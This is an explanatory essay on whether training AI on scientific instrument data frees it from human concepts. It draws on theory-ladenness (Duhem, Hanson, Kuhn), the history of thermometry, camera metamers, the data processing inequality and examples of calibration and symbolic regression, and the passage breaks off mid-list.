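# Whether scientific measurements free AI from human concepts: the theory-ladenness of instrument data

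## Why measurements are said to free AI from human thinking, and the objection

Most large AI models learn from text, images and other material that people have made. They pick up human knowledge, and some AI researchers argue that they also pick up human errors and habits of thought. One proposed remedy is to train models on measurement data from instruments such as thermometers, telescopes and seismometers. The height of a mercury column doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so a system that learns from such readings ought to be free to find patterns that no person has thought of.

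The objection comes from the philosophy of science. People decide that temperature is worth recording, build the thermometer, and rely on physics to convert the height of its liquid column into degrees. Philosophers use the term *theory-ladenness* for the way an observation or measurement rests on theoretical assumptions held by those who make it. The broader term *human framing* covers all the human choices of quantities, categories, instruments and goals that shape a body of data. If human framing shapes instrument data, a model that learns from them may inherit some of the limits it was supposed to escape.

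### Silver and Sutton's argument

David Silver and Richard Sutton make the strongest form of the claim in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Both specialise in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns to reach a goal by trial and error. Silver worked on the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton holds the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

A language model trained 5,000 years ago on the thoughts and expert answers of the time might have reasoned about a physical problem in terms of animism, the belief that spirits inhabit natural things. A model from 1,000 years ago might have reasoned in theistic terms, one from 300 years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics, and one from 50 years ago in terms of quantum mechanics. More text from the same century would not have helped much, since all of it shared the same assumptions. Silver and Sutton argue that people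 got past each way of thinking only by interacting with the real world through making hypotheses, running experiments, observing the results and revising their principles. Without that interaction, they write, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

The most recent entries on the list are a little odd. Engineers still use Newtonian mechanics, and quantum mechanics remains physicists' working theory, so neither is a plain mistake like animism. But the argument depends only on the weaker point that a model trained to imitate the thinking of its day has no way to detect where that thinking stops working.

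Silver and Sutton also argue that a model trained on the approval of human raters, as many are, can't discover a strategy whose merits the raters fail to see. They would rather take rewards from the environment itself.

Silver and Sutton ask for more than a change of dataset. The science agent they imagine monitors environmental sensors, operates a telescope remotely or controls a robotic arm to run its own experiments. A model trained once on an archive of satellite readings does none of this. Someone else decided what the archive would contain, whereas an experimenter who suspects a gap can measure something new. Silver and Sutton also don't treat experience and human data as exact opposites. They note that a dog learns entirely from experience, and that people are part of that experience. They never assert the looser idea that measurements as such are free of human concepts.

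Freeing AI from human concepts is also different from exceeding human results, which AI can no longer be doubted to do. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program from Google DeepMind, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by mathematicians, generated a hundred million more by working with a proof-checking system, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026, AI systems that began from human text proved open mathematical conjectures. But a new proof of an old conjecture still answers a question that people posed, in terms that people defined, so these results leave open whether measurement would free a system from human concepts.

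Silver and Sutton point to AlphaZero, which found new strategies for chess and Go by playing against itself. The rules of Go settle what a position is, whereas somebody has to decide what to record about the physical world. Sutton himself gives a reason to expect trouble here. In the Sequoia Capital interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his former student Khurram Javed defend a "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. They use it to argue against training on synthetic data, but it applies just as well to any set of sensors.

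### Duhem, Hanson and Kuhn

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that physicists can't use instruments without theory roughly half a century before anyone spoke of theory-ladenness. His *Physical Theory and Experiment* begins with the physiologist Claude Bernard's rule that experimenters must set theory aside while an experiment lasts. Duhem grants that a physiologist can at least try to obey. Someone who cuts the front root of a spinal nerve can report whether the limb still moves without mentioning any theory of nerves. A physicist can't avoid theory in this way, Duhem argues, because adjusting or reading an instrument already requires it. The physicist thinks of the apparatus both as a concrete object of glass and metal and as a schematic one that theory substitutes for it, and does all the reasoning on the schematic one.

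Duhem illustrates this elsewhere with a visitor to a laboratory. The visitor watches a spot of light move back and forth along a scale as an iron bar with a mirror on it oscillates. When asked what he is doing, the experimenter says he is measuring the electrical resistance of some coils of wire.

Bernard's physiologist doesn't stay free of theory for long either, because anyone who uses a thermometer or a galvanometer (an instrument that detects electric current) trusts the physics that gives its readings meaning. A model trained on thermometer readings is in much the same position, except that a file of bare numbers contains only the results of applying that physics.

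The word "theory-laden" comes from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, who was interested in people rather than instruments. In *Patterns of Discovery* (first published in 1958), Hanson (1965) imagines two astronomers on a hill at dawn. Johannes Kepler believes the earth moves and the sun stands still, while Tycho Brahe believes the reverse. The same light reaches their eyes, and they could draw the same picture. But Hanson argues that in an important sense they see different things: Tycho sees the sun begin its daily circuit, while Kepler sees the horizon drop away from a stationary sun.

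Hanson rejects the natural reply that Kepler and Tycho see the same thing and interpret it differently. Interpreting is an activity that a person can be halfway through, as a historian can be when interpreting a war, but nobody is ever halfway through seeing a line drawing as a box. On his view, knowledge is therefore part of seeing from the outset. He grants that the two men look at the same object, since otherwise the puzzle would not arise.

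Thomas Kuhn extended the idea from seeing to measuring. His term *paradigm* covers, roughly, the theories, experimental practices and chosen problems that a scientific community shares. In *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) considers a stone swinging on a string. An Aristotelian saw a heavy body falling, with difficulty, towards its natural place of rest, and so would measure the stone's weight, the height it was raised to and the time it took to come to rest. Galileo saw a pendulum, a body that almost repeats the same motion over and over, and so he measured weight, radius, angle and time per swing.

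Kuhn admits that the example is partly fanciful, since the Aristotelians left no discussions of swinging stones and seldom measured anything. But consider what the two notebooks would be worth as training data. For small swings the period *T* of a pendulum obeys

*T* = 2π√(*L*/*g*),

where *L* is the length of the string and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. The Aristotelian notebook contains neither *T* nor *L*. No learning algorithm could extract the law from it, whatever its power and however many stones the notebook covered.

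Kuhn concludes that measurements are "paradigm-determined", even more clearly than immediate experience is, because scientists choose from all possible laboratory operations those that bear on their theory. But he adds that after a revolution scientists still look at the same world, and they keep much of their old language and most of their old instruments.

### Which forms reach an instrument with no observer

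Duhem, Hanson and Kuhn are making at least three claims between them, and these come apart once a machine does the recording.

In one form of theory-ladenness, what people believe affects what they see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009, revised January 2026) gives an example. From 1875 Arthur Worthington studied falling drops of milk by lighting each splash with a flash and drawing what he had seen. His drawings showed symmetrical splashes. When he switched to photography in 1894, he found irregular splats. He then went back to his old drawings and discovered that he had recorded some lopsided splashes at the time and dismissed them as accidents. Galileo may have done something similar. He reported that a pendulum takes the same time for every swing, even one as wide as 90 degrees, and Kuhn remarks that Galileo saw more regularity than anyone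 can find now. A 90-degree swing takes about 18 per cent longer than a small one, a difference that a modern timer would show at once.

This perceptual form of theory-ladenness needs a perceiver. Hanson insists that eyeballs, cameras and electric eyes are blind. Light puts them into a physical state, but only a person has the experience of seeing. If Kepler and Tycho had each photographed the dawn from their hill, their photographs would have been the same. So the enthusiasts for measurement are right on a substantial point, because an unattended sensor removes one route by which expectations get into data.

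In the semantic form of theory-ladenness, theory shapes what scientists understand by the words they use to report a result. Joseph Priestley taught Antoine Lavoisier a test that involves mixing a gas with nitric oxide over water and measuring the change in the water level. Priestley thought the change showed how much phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release, the gas contained. Lavoisier came to think it showed free oxygen. The two men reported the same water levels, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. An instrument doesn't settle this kind of disagreement, because somebody still has to label the column of figures "phlogiston" or "oxygen". A model that receives the figures escapes the dispute unless it also receives headings, units or captions.

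The version of the objection that concerns measurement comes from Duhem. A reading counts as the value of a quantity only if certain assumptions about how the instrument works are made. If those assumptions are false, the reading is misleading, even if its user has never thought about them. Removing the human observer doesn't weaken the objection and may make the problem worse. When Bernard Katz recorded electrical activity in nerve fibres, the heavy footsteps of his teacher A. V. Hill on the stairs outside shook the equipment and showed up in the data. Katz could easily tell the footsteps from the nerve activity, but an automatic recorder would have stored both without distinguishing them.

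### From the world to a trained model

People make choices at six points between the world and a finished model. A weather station provides simple examples.

| Step | What people decide | At a weather station |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What is worth recording | Air temperature |
| Sensor | Which physical effect stands in for the quantity, and where and how often to record it | The height of a mercury column, once an hour |
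| Calibration | The rule that turns the effect into a number | A scale from millimetres to degrees |
| Filtering | Which readings to repair or discard | A sudden jump that looks like a fault |
| Labels | Which category or value to attach as the right answer | "Heatwave" |
| Learning algorithm | Which patterns the model prefers among those that fit | Gradual change over sudden change |

Three effects can follow, and they differ in how far anyone can undo them. The hardest to undo is leaving something out of the record. No later analysis can recover what is missing from the Aristotelian's notebook, so someone has to go back to the stone with a ruler and a clock.

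Theory can also affect the numbers themselves. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz wanted to measure the speed of a nerve impulse, which crosses a short length of nerve too quickly for the senses to time. He used a current to deflect a galvanometer needle and calculated durations by assuming that the deflection was proportional to how long the current flowed. If that assumption had been wrong, every duration in his tables would have been wrong, even though no data were missing. Such errors can be reversed if someone has kept the original readings and a note of the rule used to convert them. The philosopher Nora Boyd argues for storing these notes with scientific data, so that later researchers can "rewind" the processing and redo it with better theory.

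The remaining effect is to impose categories. Kuhn describes how astronomers saw Uranus at least seventeen times between 1690 and 1781 and took it for a star each time. One of the best of them saw it on four successive nights in 1769 and missed its motion. In 1781 William Herschel, using a better telescope, noticed that it had a disk, and after further study he announced that it was a comet. Anders Lexell suggested some months later that the orbit was a planet's. A classifier trained on the earlier catalogues would have learned to label Uranus consistently as a star. But the recorded positions were largely accurate, and a model that had to predict positions instead of labels might have been able to use them.

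The choice in the last row of the table would remain even if the record were complete and accurate. Infinitely many curves fit any finite set of points on a graph. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, meaning that the available data fit more than one theory or representation. Duhem gives an example from optics. Franz Neumann had proposed that the vibrations in polarised light run parallel to a certain plane. Otto Wiener calculated that, if Neumann was right, a particular arrangement of beams should produce light and dark bands on a photographic plate. No bands appeared, and Wiener declared Neumann wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the intensity of light depends on the average *kinetic* energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré pointed out that anyone who measured intensity by average *potential* energy could keep Neumann's proposal and still account for the missing bands. Duhem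 concludes that an experiment tests a whole group of hypotheses and does not show which one is at fault.

Machine learning has its own version of this objection. *Instrumented data for causal scientific machine learning* (2026) describes sensor data as a record of what happened but not why, and a single measurement can be consistent with many underlying mechanisms. An algorithm that still settles on one answer must have an *inductive bias*, the assumptions that lead it to select one generalisation over others that fit the same data. One common inductive bias favours smooth curves.

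Something like Hanson's thesis may also apply here. In *Computationally Reframing the Theory-Ladenness of Observation*, Yamaguchi and Sugio (2025) restate it in terms of probability. On their account, a theory limits which models are admissible, so they reject the common shorthand that treats it as just a prior, a degree of belief held before the evidence comes in. They are writing about scientific observation, but a close parallel holds for software, because a program that can't represent a pattern won't find it in any amount of data. Underdetermination also explains why Silver and Sutton want agents that experiment. An agent that can intervene may be able to create a situation in which two rival mechanisms give different results, instead of waiting for one to appear in existing data.

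Data made by people do not necessarily keep a model within human ideas. In Silver and Sutton's own history, the scientists who moved beyond Newton used instruments that people had designed and theories that people had taught them. One reason this can work, given by Kosso (1998) in *Observation*, is that the theories behind an observation need not include the theory being tested. The optics of a telescope, for example, do not assume either that the earth moves or that it stays still.

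Even where the two do overlap, the result may remain open. Robert Millikan, who measured the charge of the electron with drops of oil, assumed from the start that charge comes in equal units, but his experiment could still have shown that it doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a contrasting example from the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd. In a study of orgasm in female stumptail macaques, the researcher fitted the females with radio recorders but used the male's heart rate as the signal to start recording. He knew that most female orgasms occurred among females alone, and the equipment could not register these. People designed both experiments and brought theories to both, but only the second was set up so that unexpected results could not appear in the data.

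## Choosing what to measure and what a sensor records

A weather station records air temperature because someone decided that it should. People first had to turn temperature into a numerical quantity, which took until well into the nineteenth century. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). The history is a useful test of the claims about AI because few measurements look as free of human ideas as a thermometer reading.

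### How temperature became a number

A thermometer scale needs fixed points, which were hard to establish. In 1776 the Royal Society appointed a committee to standardize thermometry, since the best thermometers of the time gave boiling points for water that differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* retells Chang's account of Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva who spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the dissolved air. The airless water reached 112.2°C at normal atmospheric pressure and then boiled explosively. The steam above the water proved to be a more dependable standard.

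Even when the fixed points are secure, thermometers filled with different liquids can disagree between them. Suppose a maker marks 0 and 100 on tubes of mercury, alcohol and water, and divides the space between the marks evenly. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26. The right liquid is presumably the one that expands evenly with temperature, but the maker can't identify it without measuring the temperature, which requires a thermometer he can already trust.

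NYU lecture notes on Chang's *Inventing Temperature* describe the general form of this circle, which Chang calls the problem of nomic (law-related) measurement. Scientists want to measure a quantity *X* that they can't observe, so they observe *Y* and infer *X* from a law, *X* = *f*(*Y*). Testing *f* would take pairs of values for *X* and *Y*, but scientists need *f* to get the values of *X*.

De Luc tried to get round this by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which should give a temperature exactly halfway between the two, or 40 on a scale where water boils at 80. His mercury thermometer read 38.6, his alcohol thermometer 33.7 and his water thermometer 19.2, so mercury seemed the most accurate. But the method assumes that a given amount of heat warms water by the same number of degrees whether the water is cold or hot. John Dalton and René-Just Haüy held different theories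 of heat. Dalton argued that the mixtures must be hotter than De Luc supposed, Haüy argued that they must be cooler, and nobody could settle the dispute with the thermometers of the day.

In the 1840s the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault reasoned that if a type of thermometer measures anything real, thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. Chang calls this test *comparability*. Mercury thermometers failed it. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal glass read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other up to about 340°C. Gas thermometers in general agreed less closely. When Regnault replaced the air in one instrument with another gas, the two readings differed by almost 3°C at 320°C.

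Regnault's test needs very little theory, but it does assume that a real physical property has only one value in a given situation, which Chang thinks neither logic nor experience can justify. Regnault also used mercury thermometers, the type he had just discredited, to find the temperature of the air in the thin tubes of his own apparatus. Any error there hardly mattered because the tubes held so little air. According to further notes from NYU, he showed that air thermometers are consistent, but not that air expands evenly with temperature.

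Chang calls the solution *epistemic iteration*. Scientists begin with inherited standards, use them to do better work, and then use that work to correct the standards. Henry Cavendish measured the freezing point of mercury by assuming that mercury contracts regularly until it freezes. Claude Pouillet later investigated the same point with an air thermometer, an electrical thermometer and several alcohol thermometers, and their readings converged at around −40°C. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, based his first absolute temperature scale on Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines and revised it after James Joule's work on energy. All of them started with theory, but they could still discover that a starting assumption was wrong, because the later instruments did not all depend on it in the same way.

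A model trained on readings from an alcohol thermometer would inherit an early and rather arbitrary choice of scale. Those readings can still be converted to another scale later, because alcohol rises whenever the temperature does, so each height of the column corresponds to one temperature. Water contracts as it warms from 0°C to about 4°C and then expands, so a water column can stand at the same height at two different temperatures, and no later conversion can recover which one was measured.

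### What a digital camera leaves out

Many sensors merge different states of the world in this way, and digital cameras do so on a very large scale. The light-sensitive elements on a camera's chip register how much light arrives but not its wavelength. To record colour, manufacturers cover the elements with a mosaic of red, green and blue filters.

The usual mosaic comes from Bryce Bayer of Eastman Kodak, who described it in the patent *Color imaging array*, issued in 1976. Half the elements sit under green filters, a quarter under red and a quarter under blue. Bayer chose these proportions to suit human eyes, which pick out fine detail best in green light and worst in blue. He objected to an earlier design partly because it used sensor capacity to record blue detail that nobody would notice, and one version of his own pattern cuts blue to an eighth of the elements. Each element records only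 one of the three colours. Software has to estimate the other two from neighbouring elements, so two-thirds of the colour values in an ordinary photograph are estimates.

Video compression removes more. YouTube recommends uploading video in a format called 4:2:0, which stores four brightness values but only one pair of colour values for every square of four pixels. This reduces twelve numbers to six. Viewers rarely notice, because human vision resolves differences in brightness more finely than differences in colour. A model trained on these files never receives the missing colour detail, so its data reflect the limits of human vision even before anyone labels or describes them.

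The most far-reaching loss comes from using only three filters. Human colour vision has the same limitation, since the eye has three classes of colour-sensitive cells, called cones, and each responds only to the amount of light it absorbs. *How many surfaces can you distinguish by color?* gives the example of light at 580 nanometres, which looks yellow, as does the right mixture of light at 560 and 620 nanometres. Different spectra that produce the same response are called *metamers*, and no later stage of vision can tell them apart.

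A little algebra shows how much a camera misses. In *Physically Plausible Spectral Reconstruction from RGB Images*, Lin and Finlayson (2020) divide visible light, from 400 to 700 nanometres, into steps of 10 nanometres. That gives 31 bands, so a spectrum is a list **r** of 31 numbers. A matrix **S**, with 31 rows and 3 columns, holds the camera's sensitivity to each band through each filter. The camera's three readings are then

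**ρ** = **S**ᵀ**r**.

Any spectrum splits into two parts, **r** = **r**∥ + **r**⊥, where **S**ᵀ**r**⊥ = **0**. The three readings determine **r**∥ = **S**(**S**ᵀ**S**)⁻¹**ρ**, but **r**⊥ can vary in 31 − 3 = 28 independent directions without changing the photograph. Colour scientists call **r**⊥ *metameric black* because on its own it would register as no light.

In a simpler example with only four bands of light, the blue filter passes blue, the green filter passes green and yellow equally, and the red filter passes yellow and red equally.

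| | Spectrum P | Spectrum Q |
|---|---|---|
| Blue light | 2 | 2 |
| Green light | 1 | 5 |
| Yellow light | 5 | 1 |
| Red light | 1 | 5 |
| **Reading through the blue filter** | 2 | 2 |
| **Reading through the green filter** | 1 + 5 = 6 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| **Reading through the red filter** | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 + 5 = 6 |

P is mostly yellow light and Q has hardly any, but the camera records (2, 6, 6) for both. With four bands and three filters, there is one kind of change the camera cannot detect, which is adding equal amounts of green and red while removing the same amount of yellow. Every spectrum of the form (2, 1 + *t*, 5 − *t*, 1 + *t*) therefore gives the same reading.

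The ambiguity has limits, because the amount of light in a band can't be negative. In the toy case this keeps *t* between −1 and 5. In real scenes it makes some colours more ambiguous than others. *Differentiating Biological Colours with Few and Many Sensors* reconstructed spectra from camera readings and found that the number of matching spectra was greatest near mid-grey and fell exponentially towards stronger colours. A hyperspectral camera, which records many narrow bands instead of three broad ones, gave a single spectrum for every pixel.

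Attempts to recover the lost information show most clearly how much this matters in practice. Several groups have trained neural networks to predict a full spectrum from an ordinary photograph, and these networks score very well on the standard tests. *Limitations of Data-Driven Spectral Reconstruction* (Fu, Souza and colleagues, 2024) describes a scene containing a real red pepper and a fake one. Their camera values were nearly the same, (86, 21, 10) and (86, 21, 8), but a hyperspectral instrument showed that their spectra differ substantially at the red end. A leading network predicted almost identical spectra for the two, and neither prediction was right.

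Fu and colleagues then generated metamers by changing the metameric black part of existing spectra. Every network they tried did far worse on these. The earlier scores had been good because ordinary scenes are fairly predictable. Leaves, for instance, contain chlorophyll, which has a characteristic spectrum, so a network that recognises a leaf can make a good guess at its spectrum. But people usually turn to hyperspectral imaging when they need more than a guess, such as when they have to tell blood from paint or a tumour from the skin around it.

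However, Fu and colleagues also found that the networks could sometimes tell metamers apart when the images included the faint coloured blurs that camera lenses produce. These blurs arise because a lens bends different wavelengths by slightly different amounts, so two spectra that match in colour may blur differently. Lens designers treat the blurs as a defect, and the standard tests leave them out, but they can carry information about the spectrum that nobody meant to record.

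A photographer who suspects that two surfaces differ can take the simpler step of changing the lamp. If P and Q are the light that the two surfaces reflect under an even white lamp, then under a lamp with no yellow the camera reads (2, 1, 1) for one surface and (2, 5, 5) for the other. Silver and Sutton want agents to be able to take this kind of step.

Hyperspectral instruments reduce this limit but do not remove it. They cost more than ordinary cameras and usually have to scan a scene bit by bit, so their datasets are small. The largest that Fu and colleagues used has 1,000 images. All four of their datasets have 31 bands, about ten times as many as an ordinary camera records, but someone still chose to cover only 400 to 700 nanometres, roughly the range that people can see.

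### What no model can recover

Information theory has a general result that covers the peppers and the water thermometer alike. Let *W* stand for the state of the world, *D* for the data that instruments produce from it, and *M* for a model trained only on *D*. The *mutual information* between two things, written *I*(*X*;*Y*), is the average amount, in bits, by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. The *data processing inequality* is

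*I*(*W*;*M*) ≤ *I*(*W*;*D*).

In words, the model can't contain more information about the world than its data did. The proof is short. The information that *D* and *M* jointly carry about *W* can be split up in two ways, depending on which of them comes first:

*I*(*W*;*D*) + *I*(*W*;*M*|*D*) = *I*(*W*;*M*) + *I*(*W*;*D*|*M*).

The term *I*(*W*;*M*|*D*) is the information about the world that the model adds for someone who already has the data. It is zero because the world affects the model only through the data. The last term, *I*(*W*;*D*|*M*), can't be negative, so *I*(*W*;*M*) can't exceed *I*(*W*;*D*).

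Suppose a coin toss decides whether the toy camera photographs spectrum P or spectrum Q. The toss carries one bit of information, but the reading is (2, 6, 6) either way, so *I*(*W*;*D*) = 0, and every model trained on such readings has zero information about the toss. A larger model or a million more photographs taken in the same way would not help. The same bound applies to a gap in weather-station coverage, except to the extent that neighbouring stations carry information about the place between them.

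The bound holds for a model trained only on *D*, so *D* must include every source of information the model has about the world. A network that turns three numbers into 31 doesn't violate the bound, because its training data included hyperspectral images as well as photographs. It learned about typical peppers from the hyperspectral images, and it failed on a pepper that wasn't typical. If a programmer writes a law of physics into a model, or someone lets the model run new experiments, *D* must include that information too.

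The inequality therefore supports one part of the objection to measurement data, that training on a record can't recover something that left no trace in it. But the inequality limits only the amount of information a model can get from the record, so it doesn't imply that the model is confined to the concepts of the people who made the record. For example, it is consistent with a model finding the orbit of Uranus in the old star catalogues that listed the planet as a star. If *g* is any reversible way of rewriting the data, then *I*(*W*;*g*(*D*)) = *I*(*W*;*D*), so an odd choice of temperature scale loses no information.

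The inequality sets an upper limit on the information a model can extract from data, but it does not guarantee that the model will extract any. A poor learning algorithm may stay far below the limit. People may too, and can own a set of data for decades without working out what is in it. A model that does the computation may well arrive at an idea its makers did not have, even though it gains no information beyond what the data contain.

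Human choices about what to measure close off a discovery only if they remove information that the discovery needs, and this has to be shown case by case. A notebook with no swing times in it is missing such information, but the star catalogues kept it.

Some philosophers would say that this still gives the data too much independence. *Data, Capta and Constructa*, a conference abstract from the universities of Edinburgh and Tübingen, argues that machine-learning researchers wrongly treat datasets as raw and given. On its account, people manufacture data, and the reliability of data is in the scientist's control rather than a property of the world. The camera example supports about half of this. Bayer decided where the green filters would go, but neither he nor anyone else could control whether a fake pepper would give the same reading as a real one.

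### Which subjects get data at all

Scientists choose a subject before they choose a sensor. They have collected enormous amounts of data on some questions and almost none on others, and researchers who rely on AI may drift towards the questions with plentiful data. Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for this drift in 41.3 million research papers from 1980 to 2025 (*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, *Nature*, 2026). The papers covered biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The team left out computer science and mathematics because they wanted to study the use of AI, not its development.

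They trained a language model to identify papers that had used AI from their titles and abstracts. It picked out 310,957, or 0.75 per cent of the total. The model scored 0.875 out of 1 against experts' independent labels for a sample of papers. The team then used a second language model to represent every paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together.

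To compare breadth, they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field. An earlier preprint of the study, by Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), gives the formula for what they call *knowledge extent*:

KE = max ‖**p**ᵢ − **c**‖,

where **p**ᵢ is the position of a paper and **c** the average position of the sample. In other words, it is the distance from the centre of the sample to its most remote paper. The team repeated the draw 1,000 times in each field.

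The median knowledge extent of the AI papers was 4.63 per cent smaller than that of the other papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of about two hundred subfields. Hao and colleagues also counted how often later papers that cited the same earlier paper cited each other. The proportion of pairs that did so was 22 per cent lower when the earlier paper had used AI. Scientists who used AI nevertheless published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations.

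Hao and colleagues investigated why researchers take up AI more in some areas than in others. The availability of data seemed to matter a great deal, while funding priorities, popularity and earlier impact explained almost nothing. They expect questions about the origins of natural phenomena, where data are necessarily scarce, to be among those left behind.

The result deserves some caution because the formula takes a maximum, so a single outlying paper determines the score for a whole sample. However, a separate measure of how evenly papers spread over topics showed a difference in the same direction. The positions also come from titles and abstracts, so AI papers may lie closer together partly because they share words such as "neural network", whatever their subject. The study compares two groups of papers and doesn't show that science as a whole has become narrower. Hao and colleagues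 acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect and that they miss any use of AI that a paper doesn't mention. Most of their evidence also predates today's models, and they call their analysis of generative AI preliminary.

Other evidence from 2026 suggests the opposite. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) studied the effects of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Basic research on proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins that already had one, but Hill and Stein found no such shift yet in early drug development. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) links AI use to greater novelty and more citations, though the results depend heavily on how researchers use it.

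These findings conflict less than they seem to. A paper can be novel by the standards of its field while AI papers as a group stay close together. AlphaFold gave researchers usable structures for neglected proteins that had none, and it may have drawn them to those proteins for the same reason that AI papers cluster elsewhere, which is that researchers go where there is data they can use. If this is right, the narrowing comes less from AI itself than from the uneven supply of data, which people can change.

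Hao and colleagues ask for much the same thing. They want AI that extends scientists' ability to sense and experiment and lets them gather new kinds of data from places they couldn't reach before. An AI system that designed its own instruments might do some of that. Hill and Stein found that the rate at which scientists determine protein structures by experiment has so far hardly changed since AlphaFold.

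## How calibration and reconstruction put theory into the numbers

People usually process a sensor's raw readings, such as voltages, counts or column heights, in several steps before anyone uses them. These steps can include calibration, correction, reconstruction and filtering, and the resulting dataset is called a *data product*. Scientific archives consist largely of data products, so an AI model trained on "measurements" has usually been trained on data products.

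### From a radio signal to the position of a planet

Measuring the distance from Earth to Mars shows how many steps the conversion can take. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) does this by exchanging radio signals with spacecraft orbiting Mars. *The Planetary and Lunar Ephemerides DE430 and DE431* (Folkner, Williams and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure. An *ephemeris* is a record of where a body is at each moment.

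The raw measurement is the phase of a radio wave, meaning the point in its cycle at which it arrives back at the tracking station. Engineers convert the phase into a round-trip travel time *t*, and the distance is *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. The signal also spends time in the station's own equipment, so the engineers measure this delay before each tracking session and subtract it. An error of one microsecond in the delay would change the calculated distance to Mars by 150 metres. The error would affect every reading in the session, so Folkner and colleagues keep only one reading per session, although the station takes one about every ten minutes.

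This gives the distance to a spacecraft, but JPL wants the distance to the planet. Analysts therefore reconstruct the spacecraft's orbit from the Doppler effect, the change in the signal's frequency as the spacecraft moves towards or away from Earth. To do this they need a model of the planet's gravity, so the distances already depend on a theory of gravity before anyone uses them to work out how Mars moves around the Sun.

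Errors introduced along this chain can look like facts about the planet. In its first year around Mercury, the MESSENGER spacecraft always made its closest approach over the northern hemisphere, so JPL knew the gravity of the southern hemisphere poorly. This made the reconstructed spacecraft orbits slightly wrong, which produced a pattern in the distances to Mercury that repeated with each of the planet's orbits. Folkner and colleagues traced the pattern to its source because they knew how the spacecraft had flown. A model given only the distances might have attributed the pattern to Mercury itself.

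### Models of data, and phenomena

The philosopher Patrick Suppes argued in *Models of Data* (1962) that scientists don't compare a theory directly with raw records, because the two are so different. A theory of planetary motion describes smooth curves in space, while a tracking station's log is a finite list of phases with gaps. Scientists compare the theory with a *model of the data*, a tidied and idealised version of the record that the theory could in principle match. Suppes described a hierarchy of models between theory and laboratory. At the bottom he put matters that nobody formalises, such as loud noises and bad smells. A. V. Hill's footsteps on the stairs would also belong there.

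Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, distinguished *data* from *phenomena*. One of their examples is the melting point of lead, about 327°C. Repeated measurements give slightly different readings, and perhaps none equals the accepted figure. These readings are data, and they depend on the thermometer, the purity of the sample and the skill of the experimenter. The melting point itself is a phenomenon, a stable feature of the world that scientists infer from the data. A theory of metals should explain why lead melts at that temperature, but it need not explain why one reading was 0.3 degrees too high.

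The inference from data to phenomena can fail for many reasons, including uncontrolled background factors, statistical mistakes, faulty data reduction and instrument artefacts (Woodward 1989). Woodward writes that disputes about whether a phenomenon is real are more often about these problems than about errors of perception. If he is right, replacing human observers with sensors removes one of the less troublesome sources of error.

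Schindler, in *Bogen and Woodward's data-phenomena distinction, forms of theory-ladenness*, argues that theory can affect the data as well as the phenomena, because scientists sometimes rely on the theory under test to judge which data are reliable. Woodward (2011), in *Data and phenomena*, defends the data-phenomena distinction against its critics.

The distinction between data and phenomena is useful for AI whichever side of that argument is right. A model trained on data has to infer the phenomena, while a model trained on phenomena starts from what people have already inferred, using whatever theory they needed.

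### Rediscovering Newton's law

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) tried to recover a law of nature from observations of the real solar system. They used the paths of 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and every moon heavier than 10¹⁸ kilograms. The data covered January 1980 to January 2013 at 30-minute intervals. They trained on the first 30 years, about one orbit of Saturn, and tested on the last three.

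They began with a *graph network*, a neural network that represents objects as points and the relations between them as links. Each of the 465 pairs of bodies had a link. From the displacement between two bodies, and one adjustable number for each body, the network calculated an interaction **F**. The program then worked out the acceleration of body *i* as

**a**ᵢ = (1/*m*ᵢ) Σⱼ **F**ᵢⱼ, with **F**ᵢⱼ = −**F**ⱼᵢ,

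where *m*ᵢ is the adjustable number for that body. Nobody gave the network the masses of the planets and moons. Training altered the network and the adjustable numbers together until the calculated accelerations matched those in the record.

Next came *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that reproduces what the network has learned. The program tested more than a hundred million formulas built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It favoured those that gained a lot of accuracy for a little extra complexity. The best was

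**F** = −*G* *m*₁*m*₂ **r**/*r*³,

where **r** is the displacement between the bodies, *r* its length and *G* a constant. Since **r** has length *r*, the force falls off as the square of the distance, which is Newton's law of gravitation.

The network's estimates of the masses were off by about 9.1 per cent on average. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to about 1.6 per cent. The error was largest for bodies that hardly pull on anything else, such as the small moons Phoebe and Nereid. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration under gravity, so its mass can be inferred only from its effect on its neighbours.

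The inverse-square form was not among the assumptions, and finding it was a real result. But Lemos and colleagues had built in a good deal else:

- Newton's second law, since the program divides force by mass to get acceleration
- Newton's third law, since the forces within each pair are equal and opposite
- forces that act between pairs of bodies and simply add up
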